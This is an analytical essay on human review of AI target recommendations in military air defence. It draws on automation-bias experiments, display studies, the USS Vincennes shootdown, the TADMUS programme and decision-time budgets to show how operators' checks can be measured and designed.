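A missed launcher of this kind would be an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. Automation bias can cause both, and it played a part in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have accepted. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), this happened in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after overriding a combat system that had identified it correctly. Training that warns operators only about automation bias could make algorithm aversion more common.

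Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people respond to advice in a task much like the demonstrator's. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

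In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. After AI advice, people who got every practice round right changed their answer about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

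A change of answer may correct a mistake or introduce one, so these rates do not measure automation bias directly. A more direct measure is the share of changes that were corrections. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, that share was about half for those with little AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. The researchers collected the data in 2022, so the results show how the public responded to advice at that time. They do not depend on how well any real system performed, because the "AI" was only a label on prepared answers.

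Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores and AI background.

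The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it includes people who kept their first answer after correct advice, and many of those answers appear, from the number of trials, to have been right already. Cadets changed their answer more often when the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when it had not (4.6%). This would be sensible with real equipment, but it could not help them here because the researchers had randomized whether the advice was correct.

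The cadet results suggest that training may help, but they do not isolate its effect. Cadets also differ from the public in how they were selected and how motivated they are, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly. The design also ruled out errors of omission, because every participant answered before seeing any advice.

### What explanations change

Neither experiment gave participants reasons for the advice. The most detailed recent test of a display like Koch's gives little support to the idea, often held by designers, that reasons help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI system gave advice based on photographs and technical data. Some participants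 saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the data, written explanations, or both. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right in 75% of them.

| Display | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

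Accuracy rose because participants accepted more advice and most of it was right, not because they became better at finding errors. Averaged over displays with and without explanations, participants overrode 35.8% of wrong advice when they saw the separate verdicts, down from 41.9% when they did not. Explanations had a milder effect, raising acceptance of right advice by about five points and leaving the override rate for wrong advice roughly unchanged.

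The harm from showing separate verdicts came from cases where they agreed. In those cases, participants overrode wrong advice 25% of the time, down from 37.5% without the verdicts, although agreement was no sign of correctness in this experiment. Showing conflicting verdicts made almost no difference. Participants may have treated agreement as independent confirmation, but both verdicts came from the same language model and could share its mistakes, as can two classifiers trained on the same data.

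Other experiments point the same way:

- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and persuasive explanations made decisions slower.
- Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%, while their confidence rose.
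- Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests one mechanism. Users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to check, and they accepted as much advice as before.

These participants were not battle managers, and a car's fair price is harder to check by eye than whether a truck carries a cannon. That difference in how easily an answer can be checked may explain why explanations sometimes work, as they did in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment with uninhabited vehicles. Mishra and colleagues suggest that transparency helps most when people can use it to confirm or refute the answer, and that their own display described the system but added no evidence about the car. By that standard, the magnified image should be the most useful part of Koch's dialogue, and the heatmap one of the weakest unless it directs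 the operator to a detail worth examining. If a language model wrote the recommendation, the reasoning it gives may not show how it reached its answer.

Mishra and colleagues propose showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means. For the demonstrator, such a message might read: "Camera indicates SA-22; no radar emission detected. In trials, four in ten detections with this conflict were wrong." The figure is invented, and developers would have to measure the real one. If detections with this conflict were wrong no more often than others, the message would only waste the operator's time.

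One of the demonstrator's developers said at the start that recommendations need a proper display "in order to be well understood and accepted". Acceptance is a poor goal for a safety check, because an operator could meet it by accepting every recommendation, even the wrong ones.

### Measuring whether the check adds anything

Suppose a recogniser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful operator catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 4% of the right ones. A second operator, who is hurried but otherwise the same, catches only 20% of the wrong ones. For comparison, a third operator rejects 68 recommendations at random, as many as the careful operator.

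| Operator | Errors stopped | Errors approved | Sound recommendations blocked | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Careful | 30 | 20 | 38 | 2.1% |
| Hurried | 10 | 40 | 38 | 4.2% |
| Random | 3 | 47 | 65 | 5.0% |

These operators would look almost the same in a log of approvals. The careful operator approves 932 recommendations, the hurried one 952 and the random one 932. A headquarters can therefore report that a human reviewed every target and still not know whether the reviews helped.

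A simple measure of skill is the catch rate minus the wrongful rejection rate. It is 56 points for the careful operator, 16 for the hurried one and zero for the random one. In the used-car experiment, it was 11.6 points when people saw only the overall verdict and 12.8 when they saw the fullest display. The extra information hardly changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, a difference of 14 points.

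Whether a given level of skill is worth having depends on what the two errors cost. Leaving time aside, the check pays if:

errors stopped × cost of a wrong approval > sound recommendations blocked × cost of a wrong rejection

A wrong approval has to be at least 1.3 times as bad as a wrong rejection for the careful operator (38 / 30), and at least 3.8 times as bad for the hurried one. Both thresholds are easily met if a wrong approval kills a truck driver and a wrong rejection leads only to a second look. The ratio is lower if a wrong rejection leaves a working launcher in the path of the strike force.

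By the same reasoning, a display that raises accuracy can still make decisions worse. In the used-car experiment, the separate verdicts led people to accept about 3.7 more right recommendations and 1.5 more wrong ones per 100 decisions. That is an improvement only if a wrong approval is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrong rejection. A 98% identification threshold implies that it is 49 times as bad, so by that standard the separate verdicts made decisions worse.

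Testers also need to know how the AI performs alone. In the used-car experiment, people who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, but none of the four groups averaged more than 67%. Mishra and colleagues cite an older analysis of 106 experiments, which found that humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of them did better alone. Much of that research used weaker AI than today's. Better AI makes it harder for people to improve the results, because it leaves fewer errors to catch. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the careful operator would stop 6 and block about 40 sound ones, and the break-even ratio would rise from 1.3 to 6.6. Operators may also become less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a review that found more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

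A trial has to include enough known errors to measure the catch rate. With 50 errors, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of about 14 points either way. That is precise enough to tell a careful operator from a hurried one, but not to show that a new display raised the rate from 50% to 60%. Reducing the margin to five points requires about 370 errors.

### Five designs and what they cost in time

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce overreliance. Designers can tell users more about the AI, through explanations and confidence figures, or make them consider the evidence for themselves. The first approach has a poor record, so the more promising designs change what the operator has to do. The times below are illustrative and assume that an operator normally spends ten seconds on each recommendation, or 2.8 hours on 1,000.

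| Design | Assumption | Extra time per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before verdict | The label appears after five seconds | Up to 83 minutes |
| Own judgement first | Three seconds to record an answer, ten more for each of 100 disagreements | 67 minutes |
| Mandatory reasons | 15 seconds to state a reason | 250 minutes |
| Independent second reviewer | Ten seconds each, in parallel | 167 minutes of another person's time |
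| Planted test errors | 50 extra cases | 8 minutes |

The operator sees the magnified image and sensor data first, and the software's label a few seconds later. This should counter the habit that the eye-tracking study found, because for those seconds there is no explanation to look at instead of the evidence. Part of the delay adds no time to the decision, since the operator would have had to examine the image anyway. The weakness is that an operator can wait for the label without examining the evidence.

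**Own judgement first.** The operator has to commit to an answer before seeing the software's, as in the aircraft experiments, so that the judgement is independent. But people then defend their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%, and participants' final accuracy was far below the 76% the researchers had reported for the AI. The design suits cases where the operator is about as good as the software or has information the software lacks, such as the planned route of a friendly convoy. It is a poor choice where the software is much better.

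**Mandatory reasons.** Requiring a reason for each approval is a form of "cognitive forcing", the term researchers use for measures that interrupt quick acceptance. Mishra and colleagues note that such measures reduce overreliance but take more effort. Given a free-text box, people soon fall back on stock phrases such as "confirmed visually". A narrower question, such as "Which visible feature rules out a civilian truck?", is harder to answer without looking. At 15 seconds each, reasons more than double the workload, so they make most sense for low-confidence detections and irreversible approvals. Rejections should need a reason only if approvals do, because otherwise the extra work will push people towards approving.

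**Independent second reviewer.** If two careful operators work separately and either can block a recommendation, 8 of the 50 errors pass, but the operators also block about 74 sound recommendations, compared with 38 for one operator. If both have to object, 32 errors pass and only one or two sound recommendations are lost. Sending disagreements to a senior officer takes longer but avoids choosing between the two rules in advance. These figures assume that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If 15 of the 20 errors that the first operator missed are decoys good enough to fool anyone, the second can catch at most five more. A reviewer who sees the first operator's answer or the software's label is even less independent.

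**Planted test errors.** Supervisors insert recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the operator catches. This takes the fewest resources of the five and is the only one that measures the catch rate during routine work. It may also keep people alert when real errors are rare. However, frequent planted errors could teach operators to reject too many recommendations, so supervisors must also track wrongful rejections. In live operations, the software must remove a planted target as soon as the operator has answered, before any order can reach a weapon. If engineers cannot guarantee that, supervisors should use planted errors only in training.

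Operators can also spend more time on the cases that need it most. At its 2022 meeting, the FCAS Forum discussed how a system could meaningfully hand over to humans in case of doubt. Suppose that 40 of the 50 errors are among the 200 recommendations with the lowest confidence. An operator who checks only those has 50 seconds for each in the same 2.8 hours. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 80%, the operator catches 32 of the 50 errors and 18 get through, slightly fewer than when the operator checked everything. The operator also blocks only about 6 sound recommendations, down from 38.

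Limiting review to low-confidence recommendations works only while most of the software's errors are low-confidence. A good decoy produces a high-confidence error, and an enemy who learned which detections nobody checks would try to produce more of them. Operators should therefore also review a random sample of the high-confidence recommendations. A person should check every recommendation whose approval would lead directly to an attack, because a high-confidence error can kill someone before the sample reveals a pattern.

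## Stress, emotion and workload

An operator who catches 60% of wrong recommendations in a calm simulator may catch far fewer while a missile is approaching, or in the sixth hour of a quiet watch. Koch's first engineering task is to design automation that people can master emotionally as well as mentally, which covers both situations.

### What emotional mastery could mean

Koch never defines the phrase and proposes no scale, threshold or experiment for it. He demands it of all AI automation in one passage but only of the cognitive machines that build the situation picture in another. He comes closest to describing it in his remarks on soldierly virtues. He says bravery includes a willingness to accept wounds for the sake of the good, and temperance means creating order in oneself. He also borrows the "courage of responsibility" from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, which a soldier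 needs when answering to his own conscience as well as to an outside judge.

These virtues describe someone who feels fear and still acts well, so a steady pulse would be a poor measure of them. They are also habits that people acquire through practice. Training can build them, while the design of a machine can mostly make them easier or harder to exercise. Four parts of the idea can be tested without reading anyone's emotions:

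| Part | How it fails | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Composure under threat | The officer misreads the display or stops looking at it | Run the same scenario with and without a simulated attack and compare the errors |
| Trust that matches reliability | The officer accepts everything when busy, or switches the system off after one mistake | Make the software less accurate partway through and see whether acceptance falls |
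| Continuing sense of responsibility | The officer treats approval as a formality | Ask for the grounds of a decision immediately afterwards, early and late in a watch |
| Willingness to disagree | The officer has doubts but stays silent | Plant a wrong recommendation that a superior has already endorsed and count the objections |

The third test is the weakest, since an officer can give good reasons without feeling responsible for the result. The other three produce error rates or counts that testers can compare between designs.

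### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and comments by two of his superiors. Fogarty's team compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's combat system, so the case is unusually good evidence of how beliefs can differ from the data.

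The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of its guns had jammed, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered a hard turn to bring the other to bear. The ship tilted so far that nearly everything went flying in the combat information centre, the room where the crew followed the battle, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had also recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, where military and civilian aircraft shared the airfield.

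About three minutes after the radar first detected the airliner, the identification supervisor reported a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending only a code of a kind civilian aircraft use. The military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track, but his identification equipment did not follow it and kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. He announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen.

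A sailor checked the flight schedule and found no matching airliner, partly because the room was dark, the route crossed a time zone and the flight was late. One officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment but kept most of his attention on the boats. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because its pilots were busy with air traffic control and were not monitoring the distress frequency. Shortly before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on data about air tracks, reported that the aircraft was descending, although the tapes show that it climbed throughout.

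| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | What members of the crew remembered |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 nautical miles | 7,000 ft, climbing | 8,000 ft, descending (one operator) |
| 20 nautical miles | 10,000 ft, climbing | Starting to descend (several) |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft, climbing | 7,700 ft (one operator) |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft, climbing | 7,000 to 10,000 ft (several) |

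Several people remembered a figure of about 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had misremembered this reading as coming from before the hit.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously changed the data to fit. He also thought that the officer in charge of his section was weak and inexperienced, so he used every pause on the circuit to remind the captain's team of the aircraft. By the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the reports without looking at it. He said of the people who made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them".

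### What is disputed about the case

The evidence for the stress explanation is indirect, because nobody measured stress during the engagement and the medical team arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Fogarty's report also offers a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have read out only distances, which really were falling, and his listeners may have taken them for altitudes, since "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" could mean miles or thousands of feet. Or he may have confused the two numbers himself.

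Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision, because the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire and the aircraft could have attacked from its real altitude. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

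They also disagreed about blame. Crist censured the air-defence adviser, but the defence secretary withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. The Los Angeles Times article *Tragedy Without Blame* reported that others were less convinced that every decision on board had been prudent. Stress is a convenient explanation for an institution because it can account for a mistake without identifying anyone who should have prevented it. It can also hide poor organisation. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced officer at the air-warfare console, which in Crist's view removed a double check.

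A nearby frigate, USS Sides, provides a partial comparison. Two crew members judged the same aircraft to be a pilgrim flight, and their captain did not consider it a threat. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle, so stress may explain the difference. But the Sides' captain based his judgement partly on how far the aircraft would pass from his own ship, while the Vincennes lay directly in its path.

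Kahn and colleagues oversimplify when they describe the crew as overriding a correct identification. The ship's Aegis combat system had the right altitude and transponder code, but Crowe pointed out that its makers had never advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Its large screens could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller display and compare it with an earlier reading. Crowe recommended that engineers look for a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. That change would have helped without requiring the crew to be calmer, whether the cause was stress or a confusion of two numbers.

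### TADMUS

Fogarty also recommended a study of stress in modern warships, which could include psychological profiles of their crews. The Navy's research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), concentrated on displays and training rather than on selecting calmer people. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace the programme to two opposite errors, the Vincennes incident and one the year before, when the captain of the frigate USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless and its attack killed members of his crew. A programme that only made officers slower to fire would have made errors like the Stark's more likely.

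Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers matched events to familiar patterns in 87% of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation, and built a story to explain the evidence in another 12%. In simulator tests with existing displays, experienced officers made the same kinds of errors as the Vincennes crew. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment despite new information.

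The new display left the decision to the officers and tried to spare their memory:

- A graph showed each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, together with the reach of its weapons and the ship's. A later version added an arrow for climbing, level or descending flight.
- A row of bars showed the earliest and latest moment for each planned action, such as a warning, and which ones the crew had completed.
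- A panel listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, and the assumptions behind each view.

For Flight 655, the panel could have listed the civilian code and the steady climb as evidence against an F-14, and shown that linking the military code to this aircraft was an assumption. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, call such displays "status" displays, as opposed to "command" displays, which tell the user what to do without giving reasons. Officers who tried early versions also wanted access to the raw data before deciding to engage.

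Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display. Each team, centred on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through two crowded, ambiguous scenarios with the display and two without it. With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not at the end, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They issued warnings and aimed radar at suspect aircraft about as often with the display as without it. Team members exchanged basic sensor data by voice less often, and they rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

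These results support the display more than they support a theory of stress. Every scenario was demanding, so the experiment could not show whether the display protected people from stress or would have helped equally in calm conditions. Eight teams is a small sample, and the main statistical tests appear to treat their 32 runs as 16 separate pairs, which overstates the amount of independent evidence. The published results contain no count of mistaken attacks on neutral aircraft, the error that had prompted the programme. Officers rated the evidence panel highly as a way to avoid such attacks, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a count.

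Training was the other half of the programme. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes the plan for a final experiment combining training with the display. Eight six-person teams would get the display, computer lessons in decision-making, a teamwork workshop and practice in reviewing their own mistakes. Eight others would use the standard simulator. If the trained teams did better, the experiment could not show whether the training or the display was responsible. All the available training would have taken about 12½ hours, so the researchers gave priority to decision-making and teamwork over stress management. That choice was reasonable, because the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes needed a habit of checking altitude for himself at least as much as he needed to feel calmer.

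### Measuring workload and stress

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person, while stress is the person's reaction to demand or danger. The two often rise together, but either can be high when the other is low. For example, a battle manager with nothing to do may still be afraid.

The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how poorly they performed, effort and frustration. They then compare the six in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and each item's weight is the number of times they chose it:

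workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

If a battle manager gives ratings of 80, 10, 90, 40, 70 and 60, and the corresponding weights are 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1, the weighted workload score is 75. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take the plain average, which here is 58, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The questionnaire also depends on memory. The TADMUS teams were to complete it after each 30-minute scenario, so their scores could not show when workload peaked.

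Physical signals can track changes in stress and workload from minute to minute, but each signal also has other causes. Heart rate rises with fear and mental effort, but also with talking or climbing stairs. Pupils widen with mental effort and in dim light. Johnston and colleagues describe a plan that included recording both pupils 250 times a second and estimating mental effort from the pattern of changes in their size. An eye tracker shows where a person is looking, but not whether they understand what they see.

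A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. For example, the operator presses a button at each tone, and slower presses suggest that the main task is using more attention. Responding to the tones adds to the workload, so this method suits simulators better than live operations.

None of these measures can identify an emotion, because fear, excitement and concentration can all raise the heart rate and widen the pupils. The most useful evidence of emotional mastery combines such a signal with performance. If an officer's pulse doubles but the officer still notices that the aircraft is climbing, the design has worked as intended.

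### Automation that responds to the operator

Adaptive automation uses measurements like these to change what the software does. It records how an operator looks and behaves under normal load and compares current signals with that baseline. When an estimate of overload crosses a threshold, the software might, for example, hide low-priority tracks, pass a task to a colleague or take over routine radio reports.

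Even a fairly good detector would often be wrong. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 24 minutes of an eight-hour watch, and the software flags 80% of those minutes and 10% of the other 456. It flags about 19 overloaded minutes and 46 normal ones, so 70% of its flags are false. Engineers could require three flagged minutes in a row before the software acts, which would remove many false alarms. But Rogers had only 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, so the software would have acted with 40 seconds left.

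A second danger is that the operator does not notice the change. If the software starts labelling tracks while a battle manager deals with another attack, the battle manager may later think a colleague applied the labels. The display should announce each change, mark what the software has done since, and let the operator reverse it. Operators should agree beforehand to the changes the software may make. Overload should never give the software more authority to use force, because an overloaded operator is least able to supervise it.

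Measuring the situation is often safer than measuring the person. Software can count the tracks that need action within a minute without monitoring anyone's heart rate. The later TADMUS display took this approach by keeping the most urgent tracks in a row of buttons. The buttons moved when priorities changed, which was meant to draw the officer's attention away from a single target.

Monitoring operators' bodies also creates a record of how they react. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) criticises military funding for research that makes fighters' "interior states" available for assessment and management. It objects that such research treats people as components of a machine. In practice, operators who expect a racing pulse to affect their promotion also have a reason to avoid the sensors or hide their fatigue. Commanders could limit this by keeping raw signals on the console, deleting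 them after the watch and barring their use in personnel decisions. The log would still record each change of mode. An inquiry into a mistaken attack might want the deleted data, but data from sensors that operators try to deceive would not be reliable.

### Pilots' trust and human-like machines

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 is the best-known automation that takes control from a pilot in an emergency. It monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground, not the pilot's state, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system contains no machine learning, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots since 2014.

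Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. To avoid interfering, the system acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. This restraint matters for trust, since one pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. That is one person's prediction, but it fits the wider research that Hobbs and Li summarise, in which people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect and lose trust quickly after an error.

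The same restraint is harder to achieve in battle management because a battle manager may never learn whether a recommendation was right, whereas a pilot can see at once that the aircraft has pulled up and why. Hobbs and Li also note that operators may rely more on automation when a high workload overwhelms them. Stress could therefore increase automation bias when careful checking matters most. The DASH experiments already put battle managers under stress, so they would be a good place to measure this effect.

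Human-like features can widen the gap between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. Hobbs and Li report that owners of robot vacuum cleaners named them, compared them to pets and tolerated more odd behaviour from them. Their review also cites evidence that a picture of a human expert in the interface can affect how much people trust it, with a larger effect on younger adults than on older ones. They argue that attributing human qualities such as ethical behaviour to AI creates unrealistic expectations.

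A friendly voice that says "I'm confident this one is hostile" gives a battle manager no more evidence than a label with a calibrated confidence figure, and may be harder to contradict. Designers should leave out faces, praise and expressions of feeling. Speech can still help someone whose eyes are busy, provided it states facts such as "altitude increasing; civilian code".

### Boredom, distance and moral injury

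Too little stress also causes errors. An operator who watches a reliable system for hours has little to do, and their attention wanders. Hutchins and colleagues list boredom, along with fatigue, anxiety and fear, among the pressures on naval crews. Shorter watches, rotation between tasks and occasional planted errors can help, but operators would soon lose respect for software that creates work just to keep them busy.

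Moral distance is a different problem, because even a fully alert operator can treat the people on the screen as items to process. Koch quotes Baudissin's warning against an "uncontrolled pleasure in functioning", which Baudissin linked to unscrupulous use of force. Koch sees responsibility as something people bear for other people, in a relationship of care. A coloured box marked "SA-22, 83%" gives an operator little reason to think of the crew inside the vehicle or the family in the house beside it.

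Physical distance does not always have this effect. Drone crews may work thousands of kilometres from the fighting, but they can watch one person for days, see the result of a strike on video and then drive home to their families. Some suffer moral injury, lasting distress after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. This distress is not a reaction to personal danger, so keeping crews out of range does not prevent it.

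AI could reduce some of this distress by sparing people hours of watching surveillance video. It could also cause a new kind of distress if an operator approves a label in seconds and learns weeks later that it was wrong. This may be worse for someone who had the authority to refuse but no real chance to check the label. Pressure for speed adds to the problem. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that faster, AI-enabled combat may lead forces to see the human as a bottleneck. An officer who knows that colleagues see a pause as an obstacle will find it harder to disagree with the machine.

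Design can preserve some of the operators' connection to the consequences of an attack. The display can show who is likely to be near a target, and the people who approved the attack can receive the later assessment of its effects and should have time to discuss it. Graphic images are a poor substitute because they increase distress without necessarily giving the operator information relevant to the decision.

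### Does emotional support make killing easier?

Someone might object that an air force should not try to make its operators comfortable. Reluctance to kill is a moral safeguard, and software that soothes people could weaken it. A calm operator might approve attacks that a troubled one would question, and a force whose crews suffer less could keep fighting longer.

The opposite worry is that emotion causes atrocities and mistakes. The American roboticist Ron Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a module that applies the law of war and the rules of engagement to a robot's decisions. He hoped robots with this module could behave more ethically than soldiers, who may become violent under the stress of combat. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the robot would first have to classify people correctly, which is especially difficult when fighters wear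 no uniforms.

The naval cases suggest that neither people nor machines can safely be the only check. On the Vincennes, the combat system had the aircraft's correct altitude, but the crew believed a wrong one. On the USS Gettysburg in 2024, the identification equipment showed stale data, and people wrongly assumed it was working. Taking frightened people out of the decision would have prevented an error on the Vincennes, but it would not have fixed the Gettysburg's equipment.

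Panic and numbness both impair judgement, so distress is not a safeguard in itself. If the inquiry's account of stress is right, fear made it harder for the Vincennes crew to notice evidence that would have protected the passengers. A numb operator may also miss such evidence, because nothing prompts a second look. Reluctance protects civilians only if it leads someone to check, wait or refuse.

This lets designers separate acceptable support from the kind to which the objection rightly applies. An altitude arrow, a colleague who repeats back a critical reading and a reminder of the evidence against an attack all reduce stress by making the facts easier to grasp. Euphemistic labels, a reassuring voice and the word "lawful" in large green letters reduce it by changing how attacking feels. Trials can test which effect a display has by including aircraft that the crew should not attack. If the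 display lowers stress and crews attack fewer of these aircraft while still stopping real attackers, it has improved their judgement. If they approve more attacks of every kind, it has only made them more willing to fire.

Such a trial cannot be used to settle the last part of the objection, because crews who suffer less may make each decision better and still allow a government to continue a war it would otherwise have ended. That possibility is a reason for political limits on the use of force, but a poor reason to give operators a worse display.

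## Decision time, delegation and the power to stop

Even a well-designed display takes time to read. During an attack, the speed of the incoming objects determines how much time the crew has, and the commander has to decide in advance what the system may do when that time runs out.

### A budget of 150 seconds

In an illustrative attack on an airfield, a missile battery's radar detects an object 90 km away, closing at 600 metres per second, which will arrive in 150 seconds. The software needs 10 seconds to form and classify a track, and an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach the object, which leaves 100 seconds for a decision. An operator who needs 25 seconds to check each object can examine four in that time, so if six arrive together, two will go unexamined.

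This schedule is already tight. The fourth check ends at the last possible moment to launch, so the interception would happen at the airfield itself, with no time for a second shot.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection | Detection at 120 km allows six checks | Low-flying objects stay below the horizon |
| A second operator | Up to eight checks | Coordination can use up the gain |
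| One decision for a group | Six objects in 55 seconds | One mistake applies to the whole group |
| Narrow advance authorisation | The operator checks only the remaining objects | A wrong classification bypasses the check |

Earlier detection is the best remedy because it adds time without removing a check. Each extra check requires another 15 km of detection range, but the curvature of the earth hides low-flying objects. A radar antenna 20 metres above flat ground cannot detect an object flying at 50 metres until it is about 48 km away, which leaves time for one check. Sensors can also miss an object altogether, and then nobody has a decision to make. An Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait in March 2026. Radar never detected it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026).

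Two operators can examine eight objects if they divide the sky between them beforehand. If they have to agree on who takes each object, and this adds ten seconds to every check, each can examine only two. Together they examine four, no more than one operator working alone.

Grouping suits objects that share a launch area, speed and path. The 55 seconds include 25 for judging the group and five for confirming that each object belongs to it. This check matters most when a friendly aircraft is flying home through the attack.

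The commander can authorise the software in advance to engage objects that meet strict conditions, such as a ballistic path from enemy territory. If three of the six objects qualify, the operator can check the other three in 75 seconds. The safety of this remedy depends on how accurately the objects are classified.

### Approval and veto

Approval mode requires a person in the loop to consent to each shot, while veto mode lets the system fire unless a person on the loop objects. An operator with plenty of time can get the same result from either. If time runs out, the system lets unexamined objects through in approval mode and engages them in veto mode.

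The better default depends on what is in the sky. The table assumes that the operator picks four of the six objects at random and judges all four correctly.

| Six objects | Approval: attackers let through, on average | Veto: friendly aircraft engaged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five attackers, one friendly | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| One attacker, five friendly | 0.33 | 1.67 |

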